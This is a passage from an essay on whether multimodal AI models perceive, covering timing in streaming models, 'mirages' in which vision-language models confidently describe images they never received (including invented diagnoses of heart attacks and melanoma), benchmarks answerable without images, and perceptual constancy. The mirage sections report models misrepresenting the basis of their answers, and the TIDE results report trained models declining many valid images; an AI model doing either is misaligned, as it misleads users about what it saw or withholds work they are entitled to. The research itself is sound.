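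According to Le Poidevin, the delay is usually short because an animal whose beliefs were always out of date would soon die. Most things around us change much more slowly than light and sound travel, so slightly old information is accurate enough. He also thinks that perceiving something as present is simply perceiving it, with no extra ingredient in the experience.

The word "now" can therefore refer to three different properties of an input:

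- Short delay: the input arrives soon after the event.
- Continuous updating: changes in the object keep changing the input.
- Representation as present: the system treats the object as being there now.

Starlight keeps updating what we see, and we take the star to be present, but the light takes a long time to reach us. If a friend photographs a parked car and sends the picture at once, the delay is short, but the picture won't change when the car drives off. Someone who mistakes a recorded football match for a live one represents the play as present, although the match ended hours ago.

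### How streaming models keep time

Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, points out that engineers could pause an ordinary chat model between output tokens for as long as they liked without changing its answer. A child paused this way while catching a ball would miss it, because the ball would keep moving. Shanahan doesn't discuss multimodal input. With a live microphone, a pause can change what the model receives if the software discards audio the model can't process in time. But if the software stores the audio and delivers it late, the model receives the same sequence as it would have without the pause, and can't detect that the pause happened.

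Moshi takes in the user's voice, its own voice and its own text every 80 milliseconds. According to *RetroThinker* (2026), one network then predicts the next text token, and a second network predicts the eight audio tokens for Moshi's own voice. Moshi doesn't divide conversation into speaker turns, so it keeps processing the user's sound while it talks. This is useful because, as Défossez and colleagues note, overlapping speech takes up 10 to 20% of speaking time.

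Silence takes up steps too. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) explains that most of the tokens in Moshi's text stream are padding, which keeps the text aligned with the sound. A token's position therefore shows how much time has passed, and step 750 always comes one minute after the start. In ordinary text, a token's position shows only how many tokens came before it, so an eight-hour pause between two messages leaves no gap.

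*Vision-Speech Models* (2025) adds image input to Moshi. The extended model takes 51 to 59 milliseconds per step, well within the 80 available. It receives new audio from the user throughout the conversation, while the picture under discussion stays the same.

The Qwen-Omni models, from Alibaba, attach explicit time codes to their input. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a position code with separate parts for time, height and width. The time number goes up by one for every 40 milliseconds of sound, and all the patches of a still image share the same time number. Qwen3.5-Omni uses steps of 160 milliseconds. Its developers found that time numbers alone worked poorly for long videos, because they became too widely spaced, and that the model needed a lot of training data at different frame rates to learn them (*Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, 2026). To make the model's handling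 of time in video more precise, they put a timestamp in seconds, written as text, before each segment of video. They also added timestamps at random intervals in audio.

The choice of time code can affect performance noticeably. In *OmniVinci* (2025), one way of coding time averaged 50.3 on a set of audio and video tests, compared with 47.3 for a learned table of timestamps. But such codes indicate how far apart two frames are, not whether either is live. Replaying a year-old recording would produce the same codes again.

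Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, has built a model that alternates between processing 200 milliseconds of input and generating 200 milliseconds of output. The company's *Interaction Models* compares it with other live voice systems available in 2026. The table gives each system's average delay before replying. The ranges cover different amounts of reasoning.

| System | Delay before a spoken reply |
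|---|---|
| TML-Interaction-Small (Thinking Machines Lab) | 0.40 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 0.57 to 0.94 seconds |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 0.59 seconds |
| GPT-Realtime-2.0 | 1.18 to 1.63 seconds |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 2.14 seconds |

The company that ran this comparison also makes the fastest system in it. Qwen's developers give a theoretical delay of 0.44 seconds for audio and 0.65 for video with a single user, rising to 0.96 and 1.98 seconds with eight users at once. These figures leave out some practical delays, such as the time needed to decide that the user has finished speaking. Défossez and colleagues report a delay of 0.2 seconds for Moshi and cite an average of 0.23 seconds between speakers in human conversation. None of these delays seems long enough to rule out perception, since we often hear thunder several seconds after the lightning that caused it.

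What prompts a system to respond may matter more. According to Thinking Machines Lab, most commercial live systems rely on a separate program that detects when the user stops talking. If someone asks such a system to count their push-ups, it may agree and then say nothing, because it is waiting for another spoken cue and new frames don't prompt it to act. The company reports that existing models stayed silent or answered wrongly on tasks that required them to speak when the picture changed.

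### Old frames and new frames

Le Poidevin argues that perceived information has to move into memory to make room for newer information, because processing conflicting information at once would cause us problems. A language model's context, by contrast, can hold older and newer information together. Suppose a camera sends a model one frame per second of a desk with a mug on it, and somebody takes the mug away after a minute. Five minutes later, the early frames may still be in the context, in the same form and as detailed as the newest. The model should use the latest frame to answer "Is there a mug on the desk?" and the earlier ones to answer "Was there a mug on the desk?"

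The early frames can't contain a reliable label that marks them as old. Each token draws only on earlier tokens, so later input can't change what the model has stored about a frame. Each frame was the newest when the model processed it, so if the model had marked each one "now", the context would soon contain hundreds of frames marked "now". When it answers, the model has to determine which frame is current from the frames' order or timestamps.

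Le Poidevin describes two theories of how people date their memories. On the strength model, memory traces weaken over time, and we judge a memory's age by how weak its trace is. On the inference model, we work out when something happened from its relation to events whose dates we know. A multimodal model that keeps every frame in full has no fading traces, so it has to infer when something happened. Qwen3.5-Omni is a partial exception, since some of its layers keep a running summary of earlier input, in which older material can fade.

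Even if a model correctly identifies the latest frame in its context, that frame may not be current. If the camera freezes and the user asks about the desk an hour later, the latest frame is an hour old. To notice this, the model would need a clock, or a stream in which missing frames leave a visible gap, as silence does in Moshi.

We can say what representing a scene as present would involve without assuming that a model has feelings. Le Poidevin mentions the view that a memory represents an event as past because it disposes us to form beliefs in the past tense. Similarly, a model could represent a frame as present by using it to answer present-tense questions until a newer frame contradicts it. *TeleEgo* (2025), a test of assistants that receive live video and sound, measures something related. After a model answers a question correctly, the testers continue the stream without repeating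 the evidence and record how long the model can still recall it. This measures how well the model remembers the mug, but a model could do well and still believe that the mug is on the desk.

### Tests of order, direction and duration

The philosopher Hugh Mellor proposed that we perceive one event as following another when our perception of the first affects our perception of the second. In principle, language models easily meet this condition, because earlier frames can affect how they process later ones. Experiments are needed to determine whether the models use the order of the frames.

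Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, asked models whether three-second clips were playing forward or backward. The clips showed things that rarely happen in reverse, such as snow falling off a roof. People were right 89.2% of the time. Models with publicly available weights scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and one of them, Qwen2-VL-7B, effectively answered "forward" every time. The best model, from a group that included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, still scored about 29 percentage points below people.

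This comparison was not entirely fair to the models. They received two to four frames per second, or six to twelve per clip, while people saw about 90 per clip. People are also biased towards answering "forward". In the earlier study that supplied the clips, they misjudged 39% of the reversed clips but only 9% of the forward ones.

The evidence that training helps is mixed. Matta and colleagues trained two models on up to 5,000 forward and reversed examples, but the benefit was small and inconsistent. Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025), in *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, instead rewarded models for interpreting a video differently when it ran backward. Accuracy on their own test rose by more than 20% in the best case. So the weakness may come more from what developers reward than from any fixed limit in the models.

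Good scores on ordinary video tests don't show that a model follows events in time. Matta and colleagues cite evidence that strong models did almost as well on several such tests when researchers shuffled or reversed the frames. In *VideoNexus* (2026), a model given only the questions from LVBench, a long-video test, answered 40.5% of them correctly.

Other tests measure whether a model answers at the right moment. *Can Vision-Language Models Answer Face to Face Questions in the Real-World?* (2025) uses videos of people doing something on camera and asking about it aloud. When researchers supplied the question and the moment to answer, GPT-4o got 58.8% right. Thinking Machines Lab streamed the same kind of video from the beginning to the five live systems in the table above, with two settings each for GPT-Realtime-2.0 and Gemini, and reports scores between 41% and 59%. Because the tests used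 different procedures, these scores don't show that the newer systems have made no progress, but none of them is close to mastering the task.

In *Psychophysics of Duration Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Abbood, Fu and Collier (2026) tested duration perception by changing the speed of familiar tunes. People can recognise "Yankee Doodle" at many speeds, but when each note lasts more than a second or two, they tend to hear separate notes instead of a tune. In a 1991 experiment by Richard Warren and colleagues, the median range for recognition was 160 to 1,280 milliseconds per note. A language model can attend to the whole melody at once, so there is no obvious reason it should have a similar limit.

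Abbood and colleagues gave 21 models the eight tunes from the 1991 experiment, played as plain tones. Without example recordings, most models that received text and audio recognised only one tune in eight, the rate expected from guessing. The researchers therefore added labelled recordings of the tunes to the prompt, and seven models did well enough to continue. Most of these did best at note lengths within the human range, but their best speed changed when the researchers changed the speed of the labelled recordings. The models' apparent limit therefore depended largely on the prompt, possibly because they were comparing each tune with the examples.

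This matters for presence because people seem to hear a short phrase of music as present and also as spread out in time. Philosophers call the interval experienced this way the specious present. The human limit on slow melodies may reflect how long notes can stay grouped in it. Nothing in the models' results suggests that they have a comparable interval, although they can have information about the order and length of the notes.

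Some models carry information about elapsed time in their internal states. In *SyncRA* (2026), a linear formula applied to a model's internal states estimated how many seconds of a recording had passed. Its average error was 5.7 seconds for video and 9.0 for audio, compared with about 31 seconds for formulas fitted to shuffled time labels. A formula fitted to video states was off by about 18 seconds when applied to audio states, so the model seems to represent time in only partly the same way for both. But models that receive time codes would almost inevitably carry some of this information, and they may not use it well. Abbood and colleagues cite a study in which AI agents overestimated how long their own tasks would take by a factor of four to seven.

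### Control over the input

In 2001, the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë proposed that seeing is a way of exploring one's surroundings, which depends on practical knowledge of how movement changes sensory input. They call these regularities sensorimotor contingencies. When someone walks towards a mug, for example, it takes up more of their view, and when they walk around it, the handle appears. Someone watching television receives continuously updated pictures but can't look behind anything in them. On O'Regan and Noë's view, an input that updates by itself isn't enough for perception.

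Early experiments with sensory-substitution devices offer some support. Blind people reportedly came to experience objects as out in front of them when they controlled the device's camera themselves, but tended to notice only the vibrations on their skin when somebody else moved it. An obvious objection is that a paralysed person can see, and nobody has to move to hear rain. O'Regan and Noë can reply that perceivers need to know how their input would change if they moved, even if they stay still.

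Some vision-language models have limited control over their input. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could crop, enlarge and rotate an uploaded picture while reasoning. If such a model enlarges a corner of the 1930 photograph, it may be able to read a shop sign that was too small before. But it can't look behind a tram, and if it keeps enlarging, it will find only film grain. It is learning how a photograph responds to its actions, not how a street would, so on O'Regan and Noë's view it is at most exploring the photograph.

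A model can control its text input in the same way. Many AI agents can open a document, scroll through it and search for a word, and each action changes their input predictably. If this kind of control made an input perceptual, a contract would count as perceptual just as a photograph would.

A robot that moves its own camera has a better claim to perceive the desk. As it moves around, the mug hides some objects and reveals others, depending on where everything is. But a distance sensor that writes "obstacle 40 cm ahead" into a robot's context also responds to the robot's movements, so text can meet this condition too.

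Delay matters more for a moving robot than for a model in conversation. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus takes 377 milliseconds to produce its first text token after it receives video, by its developers' estimate, and a robot travelling at one metre per second would cover 38 centimetres in that time. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) argues that earlier tests of streaming models left out situations where the timing of a decision affects what happens next. It puts models in web environments and games where they have to do the right thing at the right time.

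Control over a camera also doesn't guarantee the practical knowledge that O'Regan and Noë require. LLaVA-1.5 learned from photographs, which never changed in response to anything it did. A model trained on a robot's movements and the resulting camera images could learn how its view depends on its actions.

### Timing in the eight test inputs

The table applies the three timing properties to the thing in the world that each input is most directly about.

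| Input | Delay | Does it keep updating? | What could mark it as current? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live camera frame | A moment | Only if more frames follow | Its place in a stream, or a timestamp |
| Photograph from 1930 | About 96 years | No | Nothing |
| Generated picture | None to measure, since there is no street | No | Nothing |
| Page supplied as a picture | Depends on when somebody captured it | No | Nothing |
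| Live speech | A fraction of a second | Yes | Its place in the stream |
| Live transcript | Slightly longer than for speech | Yes, a word or phrase at a time | Its place in the text, or a timestamp |
| Thermometer reading | Up to a minute | Yes, once a minute | Its place in the text, or a timestamp |
| Typed description | As long as the typing takes | Only if the user types again | The present tense |

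The photograph from 1930 does badly on every criterion, but it is probably disqualified because nothing that happened in the street after the shutter closed can change what it shows, not because it is old. Light arriving this year from a star 96 light-years away also left in 1930, and we can see the star. If the star had dimmed in 1931, we would see it dim next year.

By this standard, a single live frame is not much better than the photograph, because it is just as fixed once the camera has captured it. If the model takes 20 seconds to write an answer, the answer describes the desk as it was 20 seconds earlier. Only a continuing stream lets changes on the desk keep affecting the model. The stream needn't last long, since people see events as brief as a flash of lightning, though they are remembering the flash if they think about it a minute later.

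The live transcript, by contrast, can have all three timing properties. If the speaker changes their mind in the middle of a sentence, the new words reach the model almost at once. A plain transcript omits the pauses, but engineers could preserve them with timestamps or padding, as they do for Moshi's own text. Some cascades update the transcript only once per turn, when the user has finished speaking, but that is a choice about delivery, and a developer could deliver sound in the same way. If timing were the mark of perception, the transcript would be a better candidate than any uploaded photograph, even though it is text. However, it would be a way of perceiving what the speaker is saying, and if the speaker is describing a desk from memory, the transcript doesn't track changes to the desk.

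How often an input has to update depends on how fast what it tracks changes. A reading every minute is usually enough for the temperature of a room, which changes slowly, but would be useless for following speech. This fits Le Poidevin's explanation of why the delays in our own perception rarely matter.

The typed description is the only one of the eight that explicitly represents its object as present, because the user wrote "There's a red mug on the desk". The verb stays in the present tense even after somebody takes the mug away.

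## What vision models do when the image is missing

Someone who closes their eyes can still believe there is a mug on the desk, but they stop seeing it. In *Between Perception and Thought*, Beck uses this contrast to separate perception from cognition, which includes believing, remembering and imagining. On the view he first proposed in 2018, perception is stimulus-dependent, meaning it lasts only while a stimulus acting on the senses sustains it. Light on the retina sustains vision, so people can't see in the dark, though they can still think or visualise.

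Block objects that our simplest judgments about what we see depend on the stimulus just as much as seeing does. Beck replies that these judgments need the stimulus only to get started. Someone who looks at Times Square and then closes their eyes stops seeing the crowd but can still judge that the square is crowded.

Asking a vision-language model about an image that nobody has supplied is the nearest equivalent to having a person close their eyes. Any description the model then gives is plainly not stimulus-dependent. It is much harder to tell whether its descriptions are stimulus-dependent when there is an image, and most of the disagreement about the experiments is over this.

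### Confident descriptions of nothing

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) define a mirage as a model's description of an image it never received, given without any sign of uncertainty. They distinguish mirages from ordinary hallucinations, in which a model adds false details to an input it does have. To measure how common mirages are, they wrote 200 questions that presuppose an image, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and sent them to models as text alone. The set, called Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including X-rays, handwriting, birds, circuit diagrams and satellite views. GPT-5 then checked the answers, and those that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty counted as mirages.

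The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and on average they produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro read the license plate as BYR 3342, from Texas, and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked which celestial object the image showed, Gemini 3 Pro described the south polar ice cap of Mars, Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the Moon, and GPT-4.1 described Saturn.

Telling models to base all statements on the visual evidence, as such tests often do, raised the rate to between 90 and 100% for most models. The line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised it sharply. Asadi and colleagues found fewer mirages in the companies' own chat apps than through the interfaces that programmers use, but adding this line removed the difference.

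In these cases, the prompt misleadingly implies that there is an image. Still, a person who gets an email about an attached photo will usually notice if nothing is attached, and a model has the information needed to do the same. In LLaVA-1.5, for example, the backbone processes ten items instead of 586 when the photograph is missing.

GPT-5's verdicts may also be unreliable. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave the same judging instructions to a smaller model and compared its verdicts with those of human annotators. The model agreed well with the annotators when the image was blank. It counted too many mirages when the image showed the wrong thing, but Phantom-0 has no such images.

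The invented content matters most in medicine. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a mole, a heart recording, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide, 200 times each, without supplying any of them. The model reported illnesses, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis. A failed upload could therefore produce an alarming diagnosis instead of an error message. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) proposes using CLIP to check whether the image fits the question before an answer reaches the user. Without this check, the 14 models tested produced mirages for 57 to 75% of blank or unrelated images.

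### High scores without images

A mirage can also be correct. Asadi and colleagues gave four models six standard tests of image and video understanding, once with the images and once without, and compared the results:

mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%

MicroVQA, for example, has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of them (456) correctly without the images and 61.5% with them. Its mirage score on this test is therefore 43.8 ÷ 61.5, or about 71%. On average across the six tests, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the images.

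The mirage score doesn't correct for guessing. Random guessing among five options would give 20% on MicroVQA. Subtracting that from GPT-5.1's accuracy with and without images leaves 41.5 and 23.8 points, so it keeps 57% of its above-chance accuracy when the images are missing. Guessing inflates the score more on VQA-RAD, a radiology test with only yes-or-no questions. A model that guessed at random whenever the image was missing would have an expected mirage score of at least 50%, however well it read X-rays.

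Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and test, accuracy without images was higher than the accuracy the images added, but some of the counts they give elsewhere don't fit this. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 MicroVQA questions correctly without images, or 32%, and its accuracy with images was 68.8%, so the images added nearly 37 points. The counts may come from a separate run, but the general claim seems a little too strong.

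The team also trained a model that can't accept images to answer questions about chest X-rays. They used Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model that is very small by current standards, with 3 billion parameters. They trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice test about chest X-rays, and left out the X-rays. On ReXVQA questions held back from training, it outscored every frontier model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

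The small model had practised on 100,000 ReXVQA questions, unlike the radiologists and the frontier models. It had presumably learned which kinds of answer tend to be right on this test, which doesn't make it a good radiologist. But it got a top score on a test of reading X-rays without being given any, so a high score on ReXVQA is weak evidence that a model has used the images.

GPT-5.1 answered questions about a missing image less accurately when Asadi and colleagues told it that they had removed the image and asked for its best guess with a reason. Its accuracy fell on all three tests they tried. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did worse in 23 subjects and better in five. They infer that when a model behaves as if it has an image, it uses patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when it is openly guessing.

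That may be right, but the evidence comes from one model, and asking for a guess and a reason could change the answers in other ways. The result is a problem for test designers, who often look for questions that don't need an image by asking a model to guess. This method would miss some of those questions.

### Why training allows it

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. For each training question, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct answer. It is close to zero when that probability is high and grows as the probability falls, so a confident wrong answer produces a large loss.

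Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The lowest average loss that any model can reach by using both the question and the image is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains when both are known. The lowest average loss without the image is H(A | Q). The difference between them is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

which is the amount of information the image adds for someone who already knows the question.

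Suppose the training questions ask what colour a banana is, and 95% of the bananas are yellow and 5% are green. A model that reads the images can bring its loss close to zero. A model that ignores them and always gives "yellow" a probability of 95% has an average loss of only 0.29 bits. If the questions ask for a three-digit house number, and all numbers are equally common, a model that ignores the images has an average loss of about 10 bits. So training rewards a model much more for reading house numbers than for looking at bananas.

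Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the loss can't show whether a model uses the image. This holds only when the question alone nearly determines the answer. When the image adds a lot of information, the loss easily distinguishes a model that uses it from one that doesn't.

Their second argument is that ordinary training data pair each question with the image it is about, so the loss never depends on what a model does when the image is absent or wrong. They suppose that the model then answers as if it had the kind of image that usually comes with such a question. This would explain why medical mirages are biased towards illness, since medical images tend to enter the training data because they show something notable. One of their experiments fits this hypothesis. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on valid images only, its mirage rate on blank and wrong images rose from 45% to 96%.

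To find out how much images help, Ahmed and colleagues gave 4,751 questions from ten tests to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows average accuracy with and without images for the questions on which they could compare the two.

| Test | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | 12% | 89% |
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 9% | 84% |
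| Infographics (InfoVQA) | 34% | 88% |
| Chest X-rays (VQA-RAD) | 31% | 67% |
| Pathology images (PathVQA) | 28% | 46% |
| Chest X-rays (ReXVQA) | 61% | 74% |
| Educational videos (Video-MMMU) | 39% | 49% |
| Academic subjects (MMMU-Pro) | 6% | 10% |
| Microscope images (MicroVQA) | 57% | 60% |
| Expert medicine (MedXpertQA-MM) | 41% | 43% |

The gain from the image ranges from 77.3 percentage points for scanned documents to 1.2 points for expert medicine. This is roughly what you'd expect from the banana example. Nobody can guess the total on an invoice they haven't seen, but a description of a patient's symptoms may be enough to suggest a diagnosis.

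The gains were small partly because the team limited most answers to 128 tokens. This cut off longer reasoning, and GPT-5.5 often returned nothing. When Asadi and colleagues let their models reason at length on the same medical test, GPT-5.1 gained about 22 points from the images.

At least one of the five models answered correctly without the image on 2,190 questions, or 46.1%. Luck can inflate this figure, because when five models guess independently, at least one will often be right. On multiple-choice questions, the share was 61%, below the 70% or so expected from pure guessing. The share on yes-or-no questions was also below the guessing rate. On open-ended questions, where luck helps very little, the share was 17.5%, which is the better estimate of how often models can work out the answer from the question alone.

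### Teaching models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues propose a remedy called TIDE, which adds the missing cases to the training data. The first stage trains the projector to match each question with its own image rather than with others. The second stage pairs each of 3,000 questions with four images in turn: the right one, a black one, a wrong one of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong one of a different kind. Training rewards the model for answering when the image is right and for declining in the other three cases.

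The team applied TIDE to ten open models and tested them on 1,000 new questions. The models produced mirages for 45 to 88% of the black and wrong images before training and 3 to 18% afterwards. On MMStar, a test that the team had not used in training, one model's rate fell from 38% to 5%. The table gives averages over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image supplied | Mirages before | Mirages after |
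|---|---|---|
| Black image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image of a different kind | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |

A model can notice that an image is black without being good at reading images. In one variation, the team trained the model only on right images and black images. It stopped producing mirages for black images but still produced them for 92% of the wrong images. To decline correctly when given the wrong chest X-ray, a model has to compare what the X-ray shows with what the question asks. Even after the full training, the model failed to do this about a quarter of the time.

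The trained models also declined to answer more often when they were given the right image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined in 2.6% of these cases before training and in 3.5 to 25% afterward, depending on the run. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, declined to answer for 44% of valid images, and a model that declines that often avoids mirages simply because it answers less.

TIDE's success doesn't confirm the whole theory behind it. Ahmed and colleagues prove that a certain loss would rule out models that ignore the image, but the first stage of TIDE uses a different loss. Training with the loss from the proof hardly reduced mirages. Most of the benefit seems to come from the examples with black or wrong images, which supports their second argument more than their first.

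### Whether the tests or the models are at fault

Defenders of vision-language models can reply that these results mainly show that the tests are bad. Most people could say what colour a banana is with their eyes closed, but that doesn't mean they can't see bananas. Asadi and colleagues accept part of this and say they don't claim that models never use images.

The team's own data are good evidence that models do use images. The team removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without an image, which left 428 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro. With the images, GPT-5.1 answered 67.1% of these correctly. If it had ignored the images, it would have got nearly all of these questions wrong again, with only some right by chance.

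MicroVQA gave a very different result. With the images, GPT-5.1 answered only 15.4% of the 240 remaining questions correctly, below the 20% expected from random choice. This can happen because the procedure removes questions whose most plausible-sounding answer is right, so a model that still relies on plausibility will do worse than chance on the rest. GPT-5.1 seems to have used the images a great deal in one test and very little in another, so a single mirage score isn't enough to determine whether it sees.

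Newer models still depend heavily on the image when a test is hard to guess. *CueClash* (2026) tests models on where objects are relative to each other in three-dimensional scenes. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, scored 50.3% from the question text alone and 89.0% when it also had the image and numerical definitions of the spatial terms. GPT-5.5 rose from 50.3% to 78.7% under the same conditions.

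*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports a similar check on GPT-6 Astra, which also came out in September. With the visual material removed, the model passed only four of 522 tasks on all three attempts, and 67 at least once, so the test seems to have solved the problem of guessable questions. But the model still produced mirages, writing as if it could see. Asked whether a musician could reach out and touch the director, it replied that the director was too far away, and passed because the correct answer happened to be no.

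### Human hallucination and filling-in

People also report things that aren't in front of them. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina, but we don't notice it because the brain fills it in to match the surroundings. When a wall hides half of a friend, we see a whole person continuing behind it. Beck can count both cases as perception, because the filled-in part depends on what is visible around it and disappears when we close our eyes. A model that reads a smudged word correctly from its neighbours is doing something similar. In a mirage, however, the image is missing, so the model has no visible surroundings to extend.

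Hallucinations are a closer match, since they can occur with no stimulus. In Charles Bonnet syndrome, people who have lost much of their sight to eye disease see vivid figures or patterns that aren't there. On Beck's 2018 account, such an experience can be perceptual if it comes from a mechanism whose function is to produce stimulus-dependent states, much as a missed shot in basketball is still a shot. But when LLaVA-1.5 receives no image, its encoder and projector, the parts of the system with the best claim to a visual function, don't run. The backbone writes the description from the words alone.

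Anton's syndrome may be the best human comparison. People with this rare condition are blind because of damage to the visual areas of the brain, but they insist they can see and may describe a room in convincing detail. Neurologists call this confabulation and don't take it as a sign of residual vision. A mirage about a black image seems worse in one respect, because the encoder is working normally and the backbone could have detected from the encoder's output that there was nothing to describe.

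People usually become less sure of what they see as the light fades. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) degraded medical images step by step to test whether MedGemma, a medical model from Google, would start declining to answer. At the level of damage that the study treats as the breaking point, MedGemma still answered for 65% of retinal photographs with added noise, but for only 16% of blurred ones. It almost never declined with pictures of skin lesions. How often it declined therefore depended on the kind of image and the kind of damage, as well as on how much it could still detect.

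In more recent work with Casey O'Callaghan, Beck allows the same capacity to belong to both perception and cognition. Someone uses it perceptually when they watch a couch go through a doorway, and cognitively when they visualise this. On this view, mirages show that a model can describe scenes without a stimulus, but its descriptions of real photographs could still be perceptual.

Most people know whether they are looking at a couch or imagining one, whereas a model that produces a mirage typically presents its answer as based on the image. But people can also be wrong about this. In a 1910 experiment, the psychologist Cheves Perky asked people to imagine an object, such as a banana, while they stared at a white screen. Without telling them, the experimenters projected a faint picture of the object onto the screen. The participants thought they were only imagining the object, but the picture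 influenced details of their descriptions, such as which way the banana pointed. So a person's or a model's account of where a description came from is not enough to establish what influenced it.

### Comparing an image with no image

If removing the image changes answers from right to wrong or wrong to right far more often than chance would explain, the image was influencing the answers. But the model may have used only crude information from it. For example, it might detect only that a photograph shows a kitchen and then guess that the mug is on the counter. Its accuracy would fall without the photograph, even though it had never located the mug.

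If a model gives the same answer with and without the image, it may have ignored the image, or it may have used the image and reached the answer it would otherwise have guessed. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that nobody can tell from the output alone whether an answer given with an image is a mirage, and looks for signs of one in the model's internal states instead.

Removal tests also fail to distinguish images from text. *CueClash* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99.0% when given the objects' coordinates and numerical definitions of the spatial terms, compared with 89.0% when given the picture and definitions. With the questions alone, it scored 50.3%, so its answers depended on the list of coordinates at least as much as on the picture. If this kind of dependence is enough for perception, then the model's use of the list must count as perception too.

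Lewis's conditions require different scenes to produce different, matching responses. It isn't enough for the responses to depend on whether there is an image. A model that says "yellow" both with and without a photograph of a yellow banana might still say "green" if the banana were green, and finding out requires showing it a green banana.

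## What vision models do when the image is altered

A model that registers a banana's colour should answer "green" if a yellow banana is replaced with a green one. It should still answer "yellow" if the yellow banana is photographed at sunset, even though the change of light may alter more of the pixels. It has to respond to changes in the object and disregard changes in the signal that come from other sources, such as lighting, distance or angle. Psychologists call this second ability perceptual constancy, and the philosopher Tyler Burge has argued that perception begins with it.

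### Burge on constancy

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Burge distinguishes perception from mere sensory registration, in which a state varies with a stimulus but doesn't represent anything. An amoeba registers light in this way. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge thinks we can explain such responses by what happens at the organism's surface, but explaining perception requires states that can be accurate or inaccurate about things beyond that surface. He proposes that constancies distinguish perception from registration. *Structure constancy* (Green, 2015) quotes his definition of constancies as capacities to represent something as the same despite significant variation in how the senses register it.

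Size constancy is a good example. The height of an object's image in an eye or a camera is roughly

h = f × S ÷ D,

where S is the object's height, D is its distance, and f is a fixed number for that eye or lens. A 10-centimetre mug one metre away therefore produces an image of the same height as a 20-centimetre mug two metres away. Infinitely many combinations of size and distance fit any one image, which is an instance of what Burge calls the underdetermination problem. If the image shrinks by half, the visual system has to work out whether the mug shrank or moved away.

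Frogs can do this, responding to the size of an object and not just to the size of its image. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, quote the philosopher Peter Schulte's summary of the research. Scientists once thought that a frog's feeding response depended almost entirely on cells that react to small, dark spots on the retina. They later found that frogs usually ignore such spots when a large, distant object causes them, but do respond to large spots when a small, nearby object does.

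According to Burge, visual systems solve the underdetermination problem by favouring the most likely causes of an image. For example, tables rarely change shape while somebody walks around them. The visual system follows such principles automatically, without representing them, just as the solar system follows Kepler's laws without representing them. The result can be wrong, since an unlikely cause sometimes produces the image, and Burge thinks the result represents the world because it can be wrong. He calls constancies "certainly sufficient" for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary.

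Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, object that people can perceive distance without a constancy mechanism. We see how far away things are partly from small differences between the images in our two eyes, and the mechanism that uses these differences could in principle work in a creature with no constancies. Burge answers that distance has its own constancy. A red circle, a blue square and a rough black body in motion can all look equally far away, although they stimulate the eyes very differently.

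Ganson and colleagues reply that psychologists don't count every kind of stability through change as constancy. For example, a surface looks the same shade when its shape changes, but nobody calls this lightness constancy. Lightness constancy involves separating two causes of a single signal. The light reaching us from a surface depends on how much light falls on it and what share it reflects, so a grey card in the sun can reflect as much light as a white card in the shade.

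This reply seems right, because constancy would otherwise be easy to find. A language model that treats "21.5 °C" and "70.7 °F" as the same temperature represents one thing through two signals, but it doesn't have to separate two causes. Even the narrower definition may cover some text. If a friend writes that every mug is huge, the reader has to separate the mug's size from the friend's habit of exaggerating. Burge would exclude this case because the reader relies on general knowledge, and he thinks constancies belong to specialised sensory processes. A vision-language model is hard to classify by that standard, since its encoder is specialised but its backbone handles everything.

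If the objection about distance is right, a model could fail a constancy test and still perceive something. Passing one would be more informative, provided the model inferred what the particular object is like instead of relying on what such objects are usually like.

### Constancy in 155 models

*Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 155 models on ConstancyBench, a set of questions that test whether a model can judge colour under different lighting, size at different distances, and shape from different angles. Most of the questions use photographs or videos, and 25 use material from classic psychology experiments. The paper gives the number of experiments as 236 in some places and 253 in others.

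Average accuracy was 0.723 for shape, 0.588 for colour and 0.584 for size. Larger models tended to do better. The line that best fits the results is

accuracy = 0.477 + 0.120 × log₁₀(number of parameters in billions),

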